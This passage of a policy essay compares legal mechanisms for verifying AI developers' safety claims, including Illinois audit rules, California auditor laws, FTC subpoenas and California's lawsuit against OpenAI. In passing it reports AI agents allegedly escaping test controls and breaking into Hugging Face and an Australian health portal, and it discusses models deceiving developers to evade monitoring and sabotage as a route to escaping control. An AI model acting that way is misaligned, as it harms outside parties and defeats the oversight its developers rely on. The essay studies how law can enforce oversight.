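5. The regulator rules on the objection within 15 days.
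6. The platform provides the data, if necessary in a secure environment, and the researcher analyses it.

In the Anthropic Insights pilot, by contrast, Anthropic picked the research groups, reviewed their questions and made the final decisions about what to share. Under Article 40 a platform can still object, but only on a few grounds and by a deadline, and the regulator decides. One of those grounds is protecting trade secrets, so the regulator needs enough expertise to recognise when a platform is using it as an excuse.

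The Digital Services Act entered into force in November 2022, but researchers had to wait for vetted access until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The best-known enforcement concerns a simpler right in the same article, which lets researchers apply directly to a platform for data that is already public on it. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made these applications too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access.

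These cases are a good argument for taking the decision away from the platform, but they don't show that regulators will decide quickly or stand up to a platform with better lawyers. An evaluator who wants an AI developer's test logs has a more basic problem, because the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first US state to require audits of the most capable AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) compares the law with earlier ones in California and New York, which are very similar but do not require audits.

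SB 315 requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they did. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, meaning a model's contribution to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. The framework would not cover a promise about flattery or bias, but it could cover one about sabotage if the company treats sabotage as a way for a model to escape control.

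Of the legal duties described here, this audit comes closest to checking a stated safety goal, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with the company's own policy. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, which the EU's Act does not require. If the invented company had included its sabotage promise in its framework, the auditor would have to report whether the company had "substantially complied", describe any material deviation and explain the company's reason for it. Two weeks' use of a model that failed its test should count as material, but the auditor would decide.

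The auditor's access is broad but loosely defined. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed and the House sent to the governor, grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. It does not mention run logs, evaluation code or the model itself, so a company could argue that some of these aren't necessary. The company may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who can't take notes would struggle to match a million run numbers against a server index.

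The law restricts financial ties more strictly than most of the voluntary arrangements do. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would probably raise the question of what counts as a financial interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, however, the company must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. It may remove what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. Under the legislative text, the state gets the redacted copy, although a summary in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says it gets the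 full report. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the original. The company must keep the original for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The attorney general could therefore try to obtain it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redacted copy hid something.

TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the law relies on private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

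TechNet is right that standards are missing. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants took decades to develop and which are little help in judging whether a grader catches sabotage. But much of the audit would not require that kind of judgment. An auditor needs no national standard to establish that staff used a model on Tuesday but did not finish testing it until Thursday. The subjectivity comes mostly from the companies' own vague frameworks.

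### California's rules for auditors

Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 begin to address the lack of standards by regulating the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws don't require any developer to get an audit. Some headlines, including one from CBS News, incorrectly described them as requiring audits.

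Under AB 1405, anyone in California who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register with the state from 1 January 2029. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial or other interest could impair their objectivity. They can't staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Under SB 813, an auditor can also apply to become an Independent Verification Organization, a voluntary status that comes with a government credential.

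In California, a developer can decline an audit if it dislikes the auditor's requests, so the auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show. Developers have a reason to cooperate, because an audit may reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing credentialed organisations inside AI companies, which would make the current voluntary arrangement more like inspection.

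According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, California does require companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. Newsom signed that law, SB 1119, the day after he signed the two auditor laws.

Other governments are considering similar schemes. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license auditors and require large developers to hire them, DLA Piper wrote in July. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea. Congress could also override the state laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

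### Fines for breaking a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary, and to comply with it. The state can fine developers that don't. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. Illinois copied this approach and added an audit requirement.

The invented company could owe the state a penalty for ignoring the 1% threshold it set for itself. It could also change the threshold. Under the Illinois text, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If the company raised the threshold to 2% on Wednesday and staff started using the model on Friday, the public might not learn of the change for another four weeks. The auditor would at least have grounds to ask whether anyone had seen the 1.3% score before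 the threshold was raised.

The Illinois law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's inaccurate statement about its survey of 16 employees would probably be exempt. There is no good-faith exemption for breaking the framework itself, but the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

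The state fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation in all three states is $1 million, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than 18 hours. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 72 hours in Illinois. But the definition is narrow, and a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a developer could argue that it would not have to report an identical incident in Illinois.

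California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, who may be a prosecutor's only way to learn of a breach. In Illinois, the protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They may report a danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. Outside evaluators are not among these recipients, so the provision would give little help to an employee dismissed over contact with an outside safety organisation, a situation that OpenAI's Korbak and Balesni describe.

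### Safety statements under consumer law

Consumer-protection law is much broader, because any misleading public statement by a company can violate it, whether the statement appears in a safety framework, a blog post or an advertisement. US authorities are now using these laws against AI developers, but no court has yet decided whether a false account of safety testing breaks them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites Axios reporting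 that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and plans to subpoena other organisations later. Those could include outside evaluators, whose notes would be useful evidence, though nobody has reported that the FTC plans to subpoena them.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance, because the possible harm to the public outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53.

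The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. In one incident in June, an agent allegedly got into an Australian government health statistics portal.

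OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that since July the company has, among other steps, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also told reporters that OpenAI had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California disputes this and points to the Australian case.

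An external evaluator would also want to check the claim about strict controls, but the state has stronger means of doing so. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and if the case continues, both sides will have to hand over relevant documents in a process called discovery. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery can include emails, minutes and sworn testimony. It could show what OpenAI's staff knew about earlier incidents in training, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had agreed not to examine.

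The official inquiry has already produced a figure, more than 80 incidents, that voluntary access had not. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. But the state says it has learned little else. Its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes the response to its subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Whoever is right, a subpoena evidently doesn't give the state access to a company's records within weeks.

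Evidence can also disappear during a long case. Myrow reports that fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. She adds that the public gets this kind of view from a case only if the parties don't settle before trial. Even then, a judge may keep trade secrets sealed, and OpenAI can withhold confidential legal advice, just as Anthropic withholds such advice from METR.

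California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court instead counted each person who received a misleading statement. California also wants an order changing how OpenAI tests models and any profits the company gained through the alleged misconduct, which are probably more serious for OpenAI.

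Other states have sued under similar laws over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June under its deceptive practices law, among other grounds, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight states had brought such cases by November. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model. These suits concern the released product, so they are less likely than California's to show how OpenAI ran its internal tests.

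### The White House Accord

The day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), the accord mainly covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

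Like the Illinois law, the accord asks for an auditor, but it has no legal penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary, and Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A company that signed the accord and never hired an auditor would not break the law by that alone. But if it told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC or a state could treat the statement as deceptive.

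The table gives the position in mid-November 2026.

| Law, case or agreement | What it does | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Gives the Commission and its appointed experts access | Powers date from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Gives vetted researchers access to platform data | Vetted route open since 29 October 2025 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
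| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly audits; penalises breaches of a company's framework | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Regulate auditors but require no audit | Signed; registration due by 2029, with some deadlines moved up | None for declining an audit |
| California SB 53 | Penalises breaches of a company's framework | In force | $1 million per violation |
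| New York RAISE Act | Penalises breaches of a company's framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FTC inquiry | Investigates unfair or deceptive practices | Demands sent in October; no violation announced | Depends on any later case |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Alleges unfair competition and public nuisance | Filed on 16 November; no ruling | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus any profits the court orders returned |
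| White House Accord | Sets out voluntary commitments | Signed on 29 September | None |

### Whether penalties make companies promise less

If a state can fine a company for breaking its safety policy, the company has a reason to promise less in it. The invented company's promise contains a test, a deadline and a threshold, so a prosecutor with the logs could prove that the company broke it. A competitor that promises only that it "works to address the risk of sabotage" would not have to worry about a fine. A law that penalises only broken promises is therefore hardest on the companies whose promises are most useful to check.

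There is some evidence for this worry. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits, but Semafor's report gives another plausible explanation, that Anthropic did not want to slow down while competitors continued. Anthropic had also revised an awkward commitment in October 2024, before California passed SB 53, so companies evidently retreat from promises even without the threat of a fine. The dropped pledge is also only one example, and I wouldn't put much weight on it.

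The fines are also too low to explain much by themselves. A company that would barely notice a $1 million fine has little reason to rewrite its policy to avoid one. It would also have little reason to keep an expensive promise, so the low fines are a poor defence of the laws. Bad publicity and private lawsuits that cite an official finding might worry the company more.

Lawmakers have tried to limit the retreat by specifying what a framework must discuss. Illinois lists ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and risks from internal use. A company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it can do so without committing to a number. The duty to publish and justify changes helps more with existing promises, because if a company replaces a 1% limit with a vague assurance, its critics can compare the two versions.

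A company with a deliberately empty framework can still face legal action under consumer law if it tells customers that it tests every model under constant oversight. To be safe, it would have to tone down its advertising too, and some customers would notice. However, the public might then hear less about safety from every company, including the careful ones.

A minimum duty that applies whatever a company promises would deal with the problem more directly. Under the EU's Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must run state-of-the-art tests even if its own policy never mentions them, so it gains little by promising less. An American state could similarly require every framework to name at least one test for each major danger, the latest date for running it and the result that would stop the model's use. Legislators would have to avoid writing specific tests into the law, because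 a test chosen in 2026 could be useless by 2028. They could let the company choose the tests and have the auditor report whether each test could find the danger.

States could also treat a company that reports its own breach more leniently than one that hides it. Illinois already adjusts fines to the severity of the violation, but its law doesn't explicitly reduce them for self-reporting. If it did, the invented company could keep its 1% threshold, report that staff had used a failing model for two weeks, and pay a smaller fine than a company whose auditor discovered the breach.
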